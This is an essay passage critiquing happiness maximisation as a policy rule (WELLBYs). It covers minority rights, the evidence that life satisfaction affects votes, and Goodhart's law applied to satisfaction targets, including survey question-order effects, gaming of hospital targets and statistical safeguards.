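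Other people's incomes can also harm Ben even if he feels no envy. His neighbours may outbid him for houses near good schools, or buy so many cars that the bus company cuts his route. Surveys that relate satisfaction to average income can't easily separate these losses from resentment. Someone who agrees with Harsanyi could therefore still accept a fairly high tax, but not for Layard's reason.

### A majority's discomfort against a minority's freedom

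Layard's principle that policy should suit people's present state of mind has consequences beyond tax. Suppose that 60,000 people in a country want to marry someone of the same sex, and that legalizing such marriages would raise their satisfaction by half a point each, or 30,000 WELLBYs in the first year. Six million others disapprove, and their satisfaction would fall by an average of 0.01 points, perhaps because one in a hundred of them answers 6 instead of 7, for a loss of 60,000 WELLBYs in the same year. On these invented numbers, a government that adds up satisfaction should keep the ban, even though lifting it would take no freedom from those who disapprove.

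Layard and De Neve discuss a more violent case, in which you can save five people from a train by pushing a fat man off a bridge. They reply that millions would feel much less secure if such killings became acceptable. They conclude that society needs rules that make its members flourish, including legal rights, especially for minorities. They follow Bentham in denying that these are natural rights, and argue that lawmakers create them because such rights raise happiness in the long run.

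The reply works well for the bridge, because anyone might be the next person standing there, but less well for marriage, because most heterosexual people have no reason to fear a ban that will never apply to them. Layard and De Neve could instead point out that the majority may get used to the change. If the opponents' discomfort halves every year while the couples' gain lasts, after four years the couples have gained 120,000 WELLBYs and the opponents have lost 112,500, so the ban should be lifted.

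This gives the right answer, but it makes the couples' freedom depend on how quickly other people stop minding. If the opponents' churches sustain their disapproval, the ban should stay by this reasoning. The couples' right also gets weaker as their minority gets smaller, which fails the people who need it most. If 6,000 people wanted to marry instead of 60,000, the gain would be only 3,000 WELLBYs a year, and legal marriage would take 40 years to make up for the discomfort.

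Layard and De Neve also say that their philosophy helps people decide when to break a rule, for instance when lying would protect a Jew hiding from the Nazis. Most people would agree that the lie is justified. But if officials may set aside a minority's rights whenever they calculate that this would raise happiness, those rights offer little protection against officials who trust their calculations.

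They suggest that priority for the worse off gives rights a stronger basis. Suppose that the people who want to marry average 4 and the opponents average 7. Under the square-root rule, a small gain at 4 counts about 1.3 times as much as one at 7, so the first year's gain rises from 30,000 to roughly 40,000, which is still less than 60,000. If the opponents are older and lonelier than the couples and have the lower scores, the extra weight goes to them. Priority for the worse off is a good reason to guarantee everyone an income or medical care, which Layard and De Neve also have in mind when they describe rights as a safety net, but it doesn't protect the freedom of a minority that is already happy.

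Harsanyi's filter would do better. If the total leaves out people's distress at what others do in their private lives, nothing remains to support the ban. The distress of neighbours kept awake by a fair would still count, because the noise disturbs their own lives. Layard can accept this filter and keep his tax on rivalry, as long as he leaves out both the pleasure of getting ahead and the pain of falling behind. But he would have to give up the principle that policy should suit people's existing states of mind, and therefore the claim that all happiness counts equally, whatever its source.

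Another solution is to treat rights as limits on what a government may do to raise happiness. Taylor (2018), in *The Proper Role for Wellbeing in Public Policy*, concludes that governments should respect and promote wellbeing, but not maximize it at the expense of all other values. On this view, same-sex couples may marry now, no matter how many people object or for how long. Fabian and Pykett describe a theory of wellbeing that supports the same conclusion, the capabilities approach, which measures what people are able to do and be. Under this approach, a gay person in a country that allows same-sex marriage is better off than an identical person in a country that doesn't, whatever either says in a survey.

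Limits on maximising happiness need a justification, and people disagree about which rights there are and what to do when they conflict. Rights that held whatever the consequences would be hard to defend, but a government can allow an exception to prevent a catastrophe without allowing one to spare six million people a drop of a hundredth of a point in life satisfaction. It would have to admit that happiness is not its only goal. It could still use WELLBYs to choose between parks and therapy, since neither programme takes away anyone's freedom.

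## Whether elections reward governments for happiness

Politicians who accept that they ought to raise happiness, within whatever limits rights impose, still have to win elections. If voters keep governments that make them happier, ministers already have a selfish reason to do much of what Layard recommends. Otherwise, a minister who funds therapy may lose her job to someone who promises cheaper petrol, and politicians have no electoral incentive to fulfil a duty to maximize happiness. Sceptics could reply that if voters do reward happiness, the duty is unnecessary, because elections would lead governments to raise it without anyone counting WELLBYs. But elections would do this well only if the policies that win votes are also the ones that make people happy.

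### A government that wants to stay in office

Frey and Stutzer object that people who want to maximize happiness imagine a benevolent dictator. They offer a simple model of an elected government instead. National happiness H depends on things the government can influence, X, and on things it can't, Z, such as people's ages and genes:

H = H(X, Z)

The government's vote V depends on how happy voters are, but also directly on its policies and on outside factors Y:

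V = V(H, X, Y)

Politicians choose X to get as much as they can of what they want, which is

G = G(H, P, I)

where P is the private benefit of holding power and I is the ideological goals of their party. H belongs in the formula because politicians may sincerely want people to be happy, though they act on their own beliefs about how to achieve it. They also have to stay in office, which requires V ≥ V′, where V′ is the vote they need under the country's electoral system.

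Suppose a government needs 40 per cent of the vote (V′) to stay in power. If it expects 50 per cent, it can lose some votes and still win, so it pursues its own mix of happiness, perks and ideology, but if it expects 39 per cent, it maximizes votes. Frey and Stutzer conclude that a government generally maximizes happiness only if it fears defeat and the same things determine both votes and happiness.

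It follows from their vote function that a small change in policy changes the vote by

(∂V/∂H × ∂H/∂X) + ∂V/∂X

A policy can affect votes in two ways. It can win votes by making people happier, and it can win or lose votes regardless of its effect on happiness, as when longer prison sentences please voters whose lives they don't affect. Frey and Stutzer don't estimate how many votes come from either, so the model doesn't show whether the votes won through happiness are numerous enough to matter.

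### Happier countries and happier voters

*Does happiness affect how we vote?* (Ward, 2015) compared life satisfaction with the results of 134 general elections in 15 European countries between 1973 and 2012. Ward took each country's average from the last Eurobarometer survey before the vote and compared each country with itself over time. Governing parties' vote share was about 8.5 percentage points higher when satisfaction was one standard deviation higher. Satisfaction still predicted the result after he allowed for growth, unemployment and inflation, and its effect was twice that of growth.

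Neither life satisfaction nor economic growth predicts elections very well. *Happiness and Voting Behavior* (Ward, 2019) reports that satisfaction alone explains about 9 per cent of the variation in governing parties' votes within countries, and growth alone about 6.5 per cent. Voters also seem to punish a fall in satisfaction more than they reward an equal rise. The wellbeing-per-pound rule gives the two equal weight, so a government maximizing votes would be more reluctant than one maximizing happiness to adopt a reform that makes some people happier and others less happy.

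National averages can't show whether happier voters are the ones who support the government. *Happy Voters* (Liberini, Proto and Redoano, 2013) used the British Household Panel Survey, following 4,882 people between 1996 and 2008, to test whether people's support for the Prime Minister's party changed when their life satisfaction did. People were 1.6 percentage points more likely to support the party in years when they rated their lives at 5 or more on a scale from 1 to 7 than in other years, holding their finances constant. Feeling better off than the year before added about 1.3 points, and a 10 per cent rise in family income added only about 0.14.

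These effects are far too small to explain the European results. Each extra step on the British scale raised support by about 0.65 percentage points. If everyone in the country moved from 1 to 7, the governing party would gain about 4 points, less than half the gain Ward found for a one-standard-deviation rise in the national average.

One possible reason is that the British estimates exclude anything that affects all voters in the same year, so they can't detect whether people vote on the mood of the country rather than their own. Noise in individual answers also makes effects look smaller, and much of that noise disappears in a national average. But Ward accepts that national satisfaction may reflect economic conditions that the usual statistics miss, in which case part of the European result is the familiar tendency to vote on the economy.

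### Unhappiness and populist votes

Much of the later research concerns populists, politicians who set virtuous ordinary people against a corrupt elite. *(Un)Happiness and Voting in U.S. Presidential Elections* (Ward, De Neve and colleagues, 2020) combined over 2 million Gallup interviews from 2009 to 2016 into averages for about 3,000 American counties. It compared these with the swing to Donald Trump, meaning the Republican share of the vote in 2016 minus the party's average share at the previous four elections. The swing had a strong negative correlation (−0.78) with how good people expected their lives to be in five years. Among counties in the same state with similar incomes, unemployment, population density and other characteristics, those one standard deviation lower on this measure swung 4.4 points further to Trump.

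Trump was a populist, but he also represented the party out of power, so unhappy voters might have preferred any challenger. The researchers looked at 2012, when Barack Obama faced Mitt Romney, a conventional Republican. Counties with low expectations swung to Romney too, by 3.5 points per standard deviation. Unhappiness was more strongly related to the Republican vote in 2016, which suggests that populism had some extra appeal. In the Democratic primaries, Bernie Sanders also did better against Hillary Clinton in less satisfied counties.

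Most of this evidence compares places that differ in lasting ways. Such comparisons help predict where a government will lose votes, but not what it would gain by making people happier. Ward and colleagues examined how votes shifted as happiness changed in 1,328 counties between Obama's two terms. Where the change in people's ratings of their present lives was one standard deviation worse, the Republican vote rose by about 1.9 points more. However, these changes explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in how counties' votes changed. Small samples probably hide part of the relationship, but these results would still give an incumbent much less reason to invest in happiness than the correlation of −0.78 suggests.

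European evidence supports the same conclusion. In a 2017 survey of 17,000 French voters that Ward reviews, supporters of the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen were the least satisfied with their lives. Supporters of the left-wing populist Jean-Luc Mélenchon were only slightly more satisfied, while supporters of the two establishment candidates were much more satisfied. In Britain, dissatisfied people were about 2.5 percentage points more likely to favour leaving the European Union, although another study found that feelings of financial insecurity explained more of the support for leaving.

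According to a chapter of the 2025 *World Happiness Report*, unhappy voters tend to reject the established parties, and they lean to the far right if they distrust other people and to the far left if they trust them.

However, rising unhappiness is a poor explanation for the rise of populism in Western Europe. In the nine countries that the Eurobarometer has covered since 1973, Ward found no clear increase in the share of dissatisfied people. Worry, sadness and anger did become more common after 2010, and measures of life satisfaction may not reflect that change. Populist politicians may also have become better at appealing to people who were already unhappy. If so, a government could keep satisfaction steady for years and still lose unhappy voters to a better campaigner.

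### Whether happiness causes the votes

People may also be happy because their party is in power. Gray, Pickard and Munford (2018), in *Election Outcomes and Individual Well-being*, compared how people rated their lives just before and just after the 2010 British election. Liberal Democrat supporters' ratings were about one point higher after their party's unexpected success. An effect of that size could easily produce a correlation between satisfaction and support for the government, even if satisfaction never changed how anyone voted.

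Pinto, Bencsik and colleagues (2020), in *Presidential Elections, Divided Politics, and Happiness in the U.S.*, found that gaps in mood between supporters of the two parties disappeared within two weeks of an election. Gaps in how people judged their lives lasted much longer, especially in how satisfied they expected to be in future. This complicates the county study, in which expectations about the future were the best predictor of the swing to Trump. Republicans may have been gloomy about the next five years because a Democrat was president.

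Ward and colleagues ran three checks that make reverse causation an unlikely explanation for the whole relationship between unhappiness and the Trump vote. They measured each county against its own Republican record, so areas that were always Republican don't count as swings. They also removed the part of each person's answer that party affiliation could predict, and the remaining unhappiness still predicted the Trump vote. Using only interviews from before 2015 gave similar results, so Trump's campaign can't have caused the unhappiness. These checks can't rule out other differences between counties.

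Trust could also explain both satisfaction and voting, since a trusting person may think better of her life and of whoever governs. In a survey of 2,471 American voters, the odds of voting for Trump were 17 per cent lower for each standard deviation increase in life satisfaction. When the researchers added trust and political ideology to the model, the odds were 19 per cent lower. Trust, as measured in the survey, therefore explains little of the relationship.

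To limit the influence of party loyalty, Liberini and colleagues repeated their analysis with 1,520 people who usually felt close to no party. Being satisfied raised these people's support for the government by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 1.6 in the full sample. The margins of error are too wide to show that they respond more strongly than other voters, but the effect doesn't depend on loyal partisans.

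Even if happiness changes votes, the government may not have caused the happiness. Johannes Eichstaedt, who worked on the American study, told MIT Sloan that the researchers don't necessarily know why Trump's unhappy voters were unhappy. Someone who is miserable after a divorce may vote against the president, even though the president had nothing to do with the divorce.

### Blaming ministers for a death

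To find a change in happiness that politics hadn't caused, Liberini and colleagues studied people whose husband or wife had died. They matched 230 of them with 230 others who had been similar in 1991 in age, health, income and other respects, but whose spouses lived. Each matched person received the same date as the bereaved person she was paired with, so that both had a "before" and an "after". Leaving out control variables, the model is

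support = α + λ₁ × bereaved + λ₂ × (bereaved × after) + λ₃ × after

where λ₂ is the extra change in support for the government among the bereaved. Within two years either side of the death, λ₂ was −7.5 percentage points. It shrank to −5.4 points with three years on each side and −3.9 with four, and only the two-year result was statistically significant. The fading is what one would expect if support follows satisfaction, which also recovers after about two years.

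This evidence is weaker than it first appears. In the two-year model, support for the government rose by 4.5 points (λ₃) among the matched people, who had not been bereaved, and fell by only 3 points among the bereaved. The comparison assumes that without the deaths, support among the bereaved would have risen too, and it isn't obvious why it should have.

The size of the bereavement effect is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. Liberini and colleagues calculate that support falls by about 12 points when bereavement lowers satisfaction by one point, roughly eighteen times the 0.65 points they found for ordinary changes in satisfaction. Noise in the ordinary answers could explain some of the difference, but bereavement may also affect people's politics in ways unrelated to how they rate their lives.

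If the result is right, it supports Layard's side by suggesting that wellbeing itself affects how people vote, apart from money and party loyalty. It also suggests that voters punish governments for something governments don't control. A widow might reasonably blame ministers if a badly run hospital let her husband die. If that explained the result, people widowed under the Conservatives should have stopped blaming the government when Labour replaced it in 1997. The researchers found no sign that they did, but their test would probably have missed a real difference, because the effect lasts only about two years and few people in the sample could still have been angry when the government changed.

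Other research makes it more plausible that voters misplace blame. In a study of American elections by Andrew Healy and colleagues, incumbents gained 1.6 percentage points when the local college football team won in the ten days before the vote. In Spain, governing parties do better in provinces that have just won the Christmas lottery. Some political scientists defend voters by pointing out that a shock such as a flood can reveal how competent the government is. This defense works for floods but not for football, because a team's win gives voters no information about the government's competence.

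### The year before an election

A government still has a motive to make people happier even when voters blame it for bad luck. Suppose a voter's satisfaction changes by g + e, where g is the government's contribution and e is luck, and her support for the government changes by b times that amount. Raising g by one unit increases her support by b, whatever her luck.

Voters who judge governments by changes in satisfaction can remove a better government and keep a worse one, because luck also affects satisfaction. If one government adds 0.1 points during a flu epidemic that takes away 0.2, voters see a fall and vote it out. If another takes away 0.1 points during a run of good luck that adds 0.3, voters see a rise and keep it. Fear of defeat may still make each government try harder.

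Elections also reward governments for how happy people are on polling day, while WELLBYs count how long the happiness lasts. If the parks and therapy programmes in the invented example were both running when people voted, park users would be 10,000 points of satisfaction better off in total and therapy patients 4,000. At the ordinary British rate, adjusted for the different scales, the parks would win the government about 39 votes and therapy about 16, at a cost of £6 million each. At the much higher rate from the bereavement study, they would win about 720 and 290. The parks' lead is smaller in WELLBYs, at 10,000 to 8,000, because therapy works for a second year, but that year comes too late to win votes at the election.

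Therapy patients may also be less likely to vote. Ward cites American research in which depressed people voted less often, and very satisfied people were 6.7 percentage points more likely to vote than dissatisfied ones. A government that tries to win votes by raising happiness will therefore tend to neglect the people Layard most wants to help.

A government that gains votes by raising happiness also has a reason to delay good policies. Economists have long argued that governments try to make voters feel better off just before elections, and they have more reason to do so if people get used to improvements. The Latin American families who were offered new houses were much less pleased with them after 24 months than after 16. A minister who understood this would deliver the houses a few months before the vote, even if families had to live on dirt floors for three more years.

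She might do better still with a public holiday or a football tournament, which can lift people's mood for a week at little cost. The studies of life satisfaction don't show how many votes that would win, but the effect of college football suggests it could decide a close election. As long as people vote on how they actually feel, she would gain less from doctoring the official happiness figures, unless her superiors judged her by them.

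## What happens when reported satisfaction becomes an official target

Most of the evidence that people answer happiness surveys honestly comes from surveys that had no consequences. When Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald found that people who rate their jobs poorly tend to leave them, neither the workers nor any minister stood to gain from a different answer. Under the wellbeing-per-pound rule, a government would use the answers to decide which programmes to keep, so it can't assume that people would still answer as honestly.

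### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the 1970s, central banks noticed that the money supply moved with spending and prices, and some began to set targets for it. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, commented on this at a conference in Australia in 1975. As Goodhart (2006) put it, a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

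Frey and Stutzer apply Goodhart's law to the estimated relationship between happiness and its causes. Frijters and colleagues propose a public list of such relationships so that officials can use them for control. Suppose every recovery from depression is listed as worth 0.71 points. Clinics then have a reason to record more recoveries (England's talking therapies programme already has a disputed recovery target), and after a few years a recorded recovery may correspond to a gain of much less than 0.71 points.

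The psychologist Donald Campbell stated a broader law in the same decade. The more officials rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a teaching experiment in Texarkana in which contractors' pay depended on how much pupils' test scores improved. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. As Goodhart's law predicts, the scores no longer showed what pupils had learned. The lessons also got worse, a distortion that only Campbell's law covers.

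### Luck, extremes, false causes and gaming

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a measure can fail as a target: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial, of which only the last requires anyone to cheat.

Regressional failure comes from choosing whatever scores highest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write

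M = G + ξ

where G is the true value of an option, M is its measured value and ξ is the error. Suppose a government tries 100 small programmes whose true gains average 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and measures each gain with a random error of the same size. The best-looking programme will typically show a gain of about 0.28, but its true gain will be only about 0.19, because the programme that comes top has usually been lucky as well as good.

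*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, suggests that this is the easiest kind of failure to deal with and recommends correcting for it with Bayes's theorem. In the example, that means moving each estimate halfway back towards the average. Small samples need a larger correction. The psychology blog Replication Index puts the typical reliability of a single answer at around 0.6, so about 40 per cent of the variation in answers is noise. The noise largely cancels out in the average of 200,000 park users' answers but not in that of a small clinic's 20 patients, so a health service that rewards the clinics with the happiest patients will partly reward luck.

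The correction is less reliable if a few errors are enormous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that with normally distributed errors, the measure loses its value only very slowly as officials become choosier. If huge errors are common enough, however, a higher score among the top options can be a sign of a worse option. As a rough limit for such cases, they suggest selecting no smaller a share of the options than

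√(1/ρ² − 1)

where ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal. With a correlation of 0.9, officials should be no choosier than the top 49 per cent. Picking the top 1 per cent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. (AI systems trained on users' ratings face a similar danger.) A ranking of programmes by WELLBYs could easily contain huge errors, since a change to a questionnaire can produce a larger apparent gain than any park.

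Extremal failure happens when a government pushes a score beyond the range in which anyone has studied it. Ordinary people who rate their lives at 9 generally have better health and closer friendships than those who answer 5. Nobody has tested whether that holds in a population on a powerful mood drug. If such a drug moved everyone to 9, their answers would be a poor guide to their health or friendships.

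A government can also promote something that is correlated with satisfaction but doesn't cause it. Married people report higher satisfaction than single people, partly because cheerful people may find it easier to marry. A £5,000 wedding bonus could therefore lead to many more marriages but raise satisfaction much less than officials had predicted from the comparison.

Adversarial failure occurs when people game the measure. If contractors running the job scheme earn a bonus for each point that clients' satisfaction rises, they can choose clients who were about to find work anyway, or ask the question on the day a client gets an interview. They can also arrange for a low score at the start to make the gain look larger. Officials can correct for luck once they know how large its effect is, but contractors will look for ways around any correction they know about.

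### What a government can do to the number

In *Political economy of happiness*, Frey and Gallus (2013) divide the options of a government that fears defeat into desirable, dubious and illegitimate ones. A desirable option is to reduce unemployment, as Layard would want, while an illegitimate one is to commit fraud by deleting unhappy answers and inventing happy ones. The dubious options are probably the most dangerous, because officials could give a respectable reason for most of them.

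A government can raise measured satisfaction by changing who is surveyed. Frey and Gallus mention prisoners, immigrants and the mentally ill as groups it might leave out. Suppose that such groups make up 5 per cent of the population and report an average satisfaction of 4, while everyone else averages 7.5. Leaving them out raises the measured average from 7.325 to 7.5. In a country of 60 million, that would look like a gain of 10.5 million WELLBYs a year, almost as much as an extra percentage point of growth would produce in a decade. Many household surveys already omit prisoners because they are hard to interview, so an official could give the same reason for excluding them.

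Officials can also raise the average without changing who is eligible. They could send reminders to people in prosperous areas who haven't replied, but not to people in areas of high unemployment. Afterwards they could discard very low scores by claiming that people who answer 0 aren't taking the survey seriously.

The survey date affects some measures more than others. Frey and Gallus suggest that a government might hold the survey in spring or on Valentine's Day to improve its results. In American data from 2008 to 2010, people reported better moods at weekends, a small improvement on Valentine's Day and a much larger one around Christmas. Their ratings of their lives as a whole hardly varied over the week. Moving interviews to Saturday would therefore help a minister whose target was people's mood, but probably not one whose target was life satisfaction.

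A government can also switch to a more favorable indicator and present it as a better measure. Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024), in *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, studied how 1,581 British adults understood a question that asks people to place their lives on a ladder from worst to best. They found that the question made people think of power and wealth. A government that had made people richer but lonelier would therefore have a reason to prefer the ladder to a question about how they felt yesterday.

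### How one question moved a nation's score

The clearest evidence that question order matters comes from a mistake by Gallup. From January 2008, the company telephoned 1,000 American adults a day and asked them to rate their lives on the ladder, from 0 to 10. Because it was an election year, the interviewers asked about politics first. Deaton's *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans* reports that the average jumped on 6 April 2009 by an amount that would normally require incomes to more than double. Nothing in the day's main news, which included an earthquake in Italy and a country music award, seems to explain the jump, and the economy was still in crisis.

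The jump came from the questionnaire. Since early January 2009, Gallup had asked a random half of respondents the political questions before the ladder question and the other half no political questions. Those asked about politics rated their lives about 0.6 points lower, a difference as large as the fall in the average over all of 2008, the year of the financial crash. Deaton calculates that three-quarters of the population would have to lose their jobs to lower the average by that much.

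On 6 April Gallup added a question asking people whether they were satisfied with their personal lives, to turn their minds away from politics. The gap fell below 0.1, then disappeared in August, when Gallup cut the political questions to one about President Obama.

The political questions also affected answers later in the interview. People who had answered them were 3.6 percentage points less likely to be satisfied with their standard of living, although about 16 other questions came in between. Their reports of happiness, smiling and enjoyment hardly changed. Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, later found that a question about the direction of the country lowered people's ratings only if they disapproved of it. An unpopular government would therefore gain most from moving such a question to the end of the interview.

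The order of survey questions can also raise scores. *Unpacking the determinants of life satisfaction* found, in an experiment with university students, that average satisfaction with life as a whole was higher when students were asked about particular areas of life beforehand. Their answers were also more reliable. A department that wanted a higher score could adopt this order and truthfully say that it had improved the survey.

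### The fourth programme

Suppose a department adds a fourth programme to the parks, the therapy and the job scheme. It spends £100,000 to change the order of the questions in a survey that represents 200,000 people, and their average score rises by 0.3 for a year, half the effect Gallup produced by accident. This yields 60,000 apparent WELLBYs.

| Programme | Cost | WELLBYs | Cost per WELLBY |
|---|---|---|---|
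| New question order | £100,000 | 60,000 (apparent) | about £1.67 |
| Parks | £6 million | 10,000 | £600 |
| Therapy | £6 million | 8,000 | £750 |
| Job scheme | £6 million | 6,900 | about £870 |

The wellbeing-per-pound rule ranks the new question order first, with a score about 360 times that of the parks. A government with £6 million would fund the new question order and then have to cut £100,000 from the parks.

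Frijters and colleagues could fairly reply that the programme produces no WELLBYs because nobody is happier. But officials can see only the scores, and a 7 that results from a more favourably worded questionnaire looks the same as any other 7, so they have to find out why the scores rose.

In practice, officials would introduce the new question order as a routine survey revision rather than propose it as a programme, and it would make whatever else the government was doing at the time look more effective. If they measured the effect of the parks by comparing scores before and after the revision, they would find a gain of 0.35 instead of 0.05, or 70,000 WELLBYs instead of 10,000.

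### When answers move money

Respondents can distort the figures too. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, expect left-wing voters under a right-wing government to understate their happiness and right-wing voters to overstate it. Frey (2012), in *Happiness And Public Policies*, contrasts this with national income. To raise measured consumption, a person has to buy something she doesn't want, but she can misreport her happiness with no penalty except a bad conscience. He assumes, without offering evidence, that this would trouble few people.

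A single lie also has almost no effect on the average. In a national sample of 150,000, answering 2 instead of 7 lowers it by about 0.00003 points. But people vote even though one vote hardly ever changes the result, so some would probably lie anyway to express what they think of the government. Supporters' and opponents' exaggerations would offset each other, but perhaps not completely. *Political Differences in Past, Present, and Future Life Satisfaction*, which used surveys of 6,536 Americans between 2002 and 2010, found that Republicans' ratings of their lives were more sensitive than Democrats' to the political climate. The surveys can't show how much of this sensitivity was real feeling rather than protest.

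Local figures are much easier to distort. If a survey reaches 60 people in a neighbourhood, and a residents' association persuades 20 of them to answer 4 instead of 7, the average falls by a whole point. The neighbourhood would then look like a good place to spend money meant to reduce misery. In the 1970s, Campbell predicted that local political organizations would campaign for particular survey answers as they do for votes.

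### What happened to similar targets

There is no clear case of a government that maximizes only satisfaction, so evidence about gaming has to come from other targets. Hospitals are the best source, because they have long asked patients how satisfied they are.

In 2012 Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of almost 52,000 American adults who had rated their doctors. In the following year, the most satisfied quarter had 12 per cent higher odds of a hospital admission than the least satisfied quarter, and their care cost about 9 per cent more. Among the people followed for longer, about four years on average, the most satisfied were 26 per cent more likely to die. The researchers adjusted for age, income, illness and earlier use of health care, but very sick people may still have seen more of their doctors and felt more grateful to them. In a 2013 review of 55 studies, Cathal Doyle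 and colleagues found that better patient experience generally went with safer and more effective care. Fenton's study is a reason to be wary of using satisfaction as a substitute for health, but it is not evidence of gaming. It matters less to Layard, who values satisfaction for its own sake.

American hospitals later faced a target much closer to happiness. From 2012, Medicare, the public insurer for older people, adjusted their payments partly according to patients' survey answers, including how often staff had controlled their pain well. Doctors complained that this pressured them to prescribe opioids during an addiction epidemic. The government removed the pain questions from the payment formula starting in October 2017, although it said it knew of no study linking the scores to prescribing. A later study of surgical patients in Michigan also found no link between hospitals' prescribing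 and their scores.

In their last year, the pain questions were one of eight parts of a patient-experience score that made up a quarter of each hospital's mark. About 2 per cent of basic Medicare payments depended on the whole mark, so the pain questions affected less than a tenth of one per cent of those payments. That may be why researchers found no effect. A government that allocated its whole budget by satisfaction would create a far stronger incentive. Officials may also have to abandon a target that people suspect of doing harm, even without proof, as they did with the pain questions.

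Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found much better evidence of gaming in England, where the government published star ratings for hospitals and ambulance services from 2001 and threatened the jobs of managers whose organisations did badly. Ambulances had to reach 75 per cent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes, and inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their recorded times. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

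The targets also did some good. The share of emergency patients who waited more than four hours fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to about 5 per cent in 2004, and some of that improvement was surely real. A utilitarian might accept some cheating in return, though Bevan and Hood point out that nobody was systematically checking how much cheating took place.

English ambulance services recorded their own response times, so their experience applies best to clinics, schools and contractors that collect the satisfaction ratings their own funding depends on. It applies less to a national statistics office, which has less to gain from a high score. Satisfaction ratings would also be harder to audit than an ambulance log.

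A national index is better compared with other official statistics. Frey and Gallus report that Argentina gave its inflation rate as 9.7 per cent in 2012, when the true figure was close to 24. To qualify for the euro, countries had to keep deficits below 3 per cent of GDP and debts below 60 per cent. Frey and Stutzer describe how several used accounting tricks to appear to comply. In a 2010 report on Greece, the European Commission found deliberate misreporting. By then the Greek government had raised its figure for the 2008 deficit from 5 to 7.7 per cent of GDP.

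Most governments don't behave like Argentina's, and cases chosen because someone got caught can't show how common cheating is. Frey and Gallus nevertheless think the temptation would be stronger with happiness, because everyone would be watching a single number. Argentina's critics could check shop prices for themselves, as the economist Alberto Cavallo did by collecting them from supermarket websites. A country's happiness can't be checked that way, but a private polling company can ask the same question and publish its own average. If the official score kept rising and the private one didn't, voters would have reason to be suspicious.

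### Which safeguards would help

An independent statistics office is the obvious protection. Frey and Gallus compare it to an independent central bank, though Frey doubts that any public body can escape political pressure altogether. His doubt is supported by what happened in Greece, where the statistician Andreas Georgiou took over the statistics office in 2010 and produced deficit figures that the European Union accepted. Greek courts later convicted him of breach of duty over how he had released them. Independence makes it harder for ministers to invent answers or choose a convenient date, but it doesn't stop voters from lying or clinics from coaching their patients.

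Fixed questions would prevent the fourth programme. The statistics office could announce that the life satisfaction question will always come first and keep the same wording. If it had to change anything, it could give the old version to a random half of the sample and the new version to the other half. It could also add a question like Gallup's to turn people's attention back to their own lives, but World Happiness Report (2013) warns that such a question may itself affect the answers. The mix of people who reply could still change, so the office would also have to publish response rates for different groups.

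Frey wants trade unions, environmental groups and others to publish competing happiness indices. A government would struggle to manipulate all of them, but it could easily boast about whichever had gone up. If each of five measures had an independent 50 per cent chance of rising in any year, at least one would rise in 97 per cent of years. Real measures move together more than that, but the government should still have to say in advance which ones it will report. Somebody would also have to weight the measures before the wellbeing-per-pound rule could use them.

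A government could try to prevent gaming by hiding the indicator. For example, an inspector could pick one of ten questions at random at the end of the year and judge clinics on that one, so that coaching patients for a single question would be unlikely to help. Bevan and Hood recommended making assessment less predictable for similar reasons. This could work for clinics, but not for a whole government. Voters can't hold ministers to a measure they don't know, and officials can't choose the policies that produce the most WELLBYs without knowing how WELLBYs are measured.

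People's behaviour is a useful check on whether large changes in reported satisfaction are real. If average satisfaction rose by 0.3 points but people left their jobs and partners as often as before, slept no better and took as many sick days, that would be a reason to examine the questionnaire. The check would miss an exaggeration of a few hundredths of a point, which is enough to change the ranking of the parks. It would also stop working if ministers got credit for reducing sick days, since employers and doctors could then record fewer of them.

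Randomized trials are best at correcting for question order and for gains credited to the wrong cause. If people with and without therapy answer the same questionnaire, a question order that encourages higher scores raises both groups' results, and the effect disappears when evaluators subtract one from the other. But patients know whether they got the therapy, and those who did may overstate their satisfaction because they want the programme to continue. The entire measured gain from the parks could come from one user in twenty saying 8 instead of 7 out of gratitude.

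Evaluators can reduce this problem by hiring a separate organisation to ask the question without mentioning the programme. Loewenstein and Ubel's patients with Parkinson's disease didn't flatter their clinic, which is encouraging, but nobody's funding depended on their answers. When a government picks the best of a hundred results, that result may be partly due to luck even if the trial was perfect, so the government should repeat the trial before spending £6 million.

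### Is happiness easier to fake than GDP?

Layard's defenders can answer that people game every target. According to Frey and Gallus, some countries, such as Italy, have raised their reported national income by counting parts of the shadow economy, and governments have lowered reported unemployment by leaving out the long-term unemployed. Nobody concludes from this that statisticians should stop measuring income or unemployment. Question-order effects don't make happiness surveys worthless either. *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?* argues that people's answers can draw on stable information about their lives even if the previous question also influences them. Gallup nearly eliminated the effect by adding one question.

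This defence works well for a government that uses income, health and satisfaction measures, because it loses only part of its information if someone corrupts one of them. A government that counts only satisfaction has no other official measure to show that something is wrong.

Experiments could settle whether happiness is unusually easy to fake. A polling company could tell a random half of its respondents that the government will use their answers to judge ministers or allocate money, and compare the two halves' answers. Even a shift of 0.05 would be a serious problem for comparisons as close as the one between parks and therapy.

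Testing for manipulation by officials would take longer. The government could choose some councils at random and pay them according to their official satisfaction scores, while an outside company asked other residents in every council the same question. If only the official scores rose in the paid councils, officials there were probably gaming the target. If both scores rose and fewer people left their jobs, the councils had probably made people happier. The government could pay another group of councils according to their employment figures and check those against an outside survey in the same way. If satisfaction and employment figures were equally easy to fake, anyone who opposed a happiness target for that reason would have to oppose employment targets too.

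## Using happiness research to design institutions instead

People have a reason to corrupt happiness figures only if money, jobs or votes depend on them, so one way to protect the figures is to stop using them as a target. The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer recommend this. They would instead use happiness research to find out which political institutions best let people pursue their own aims, and then leave the choice of policies to those institutions.

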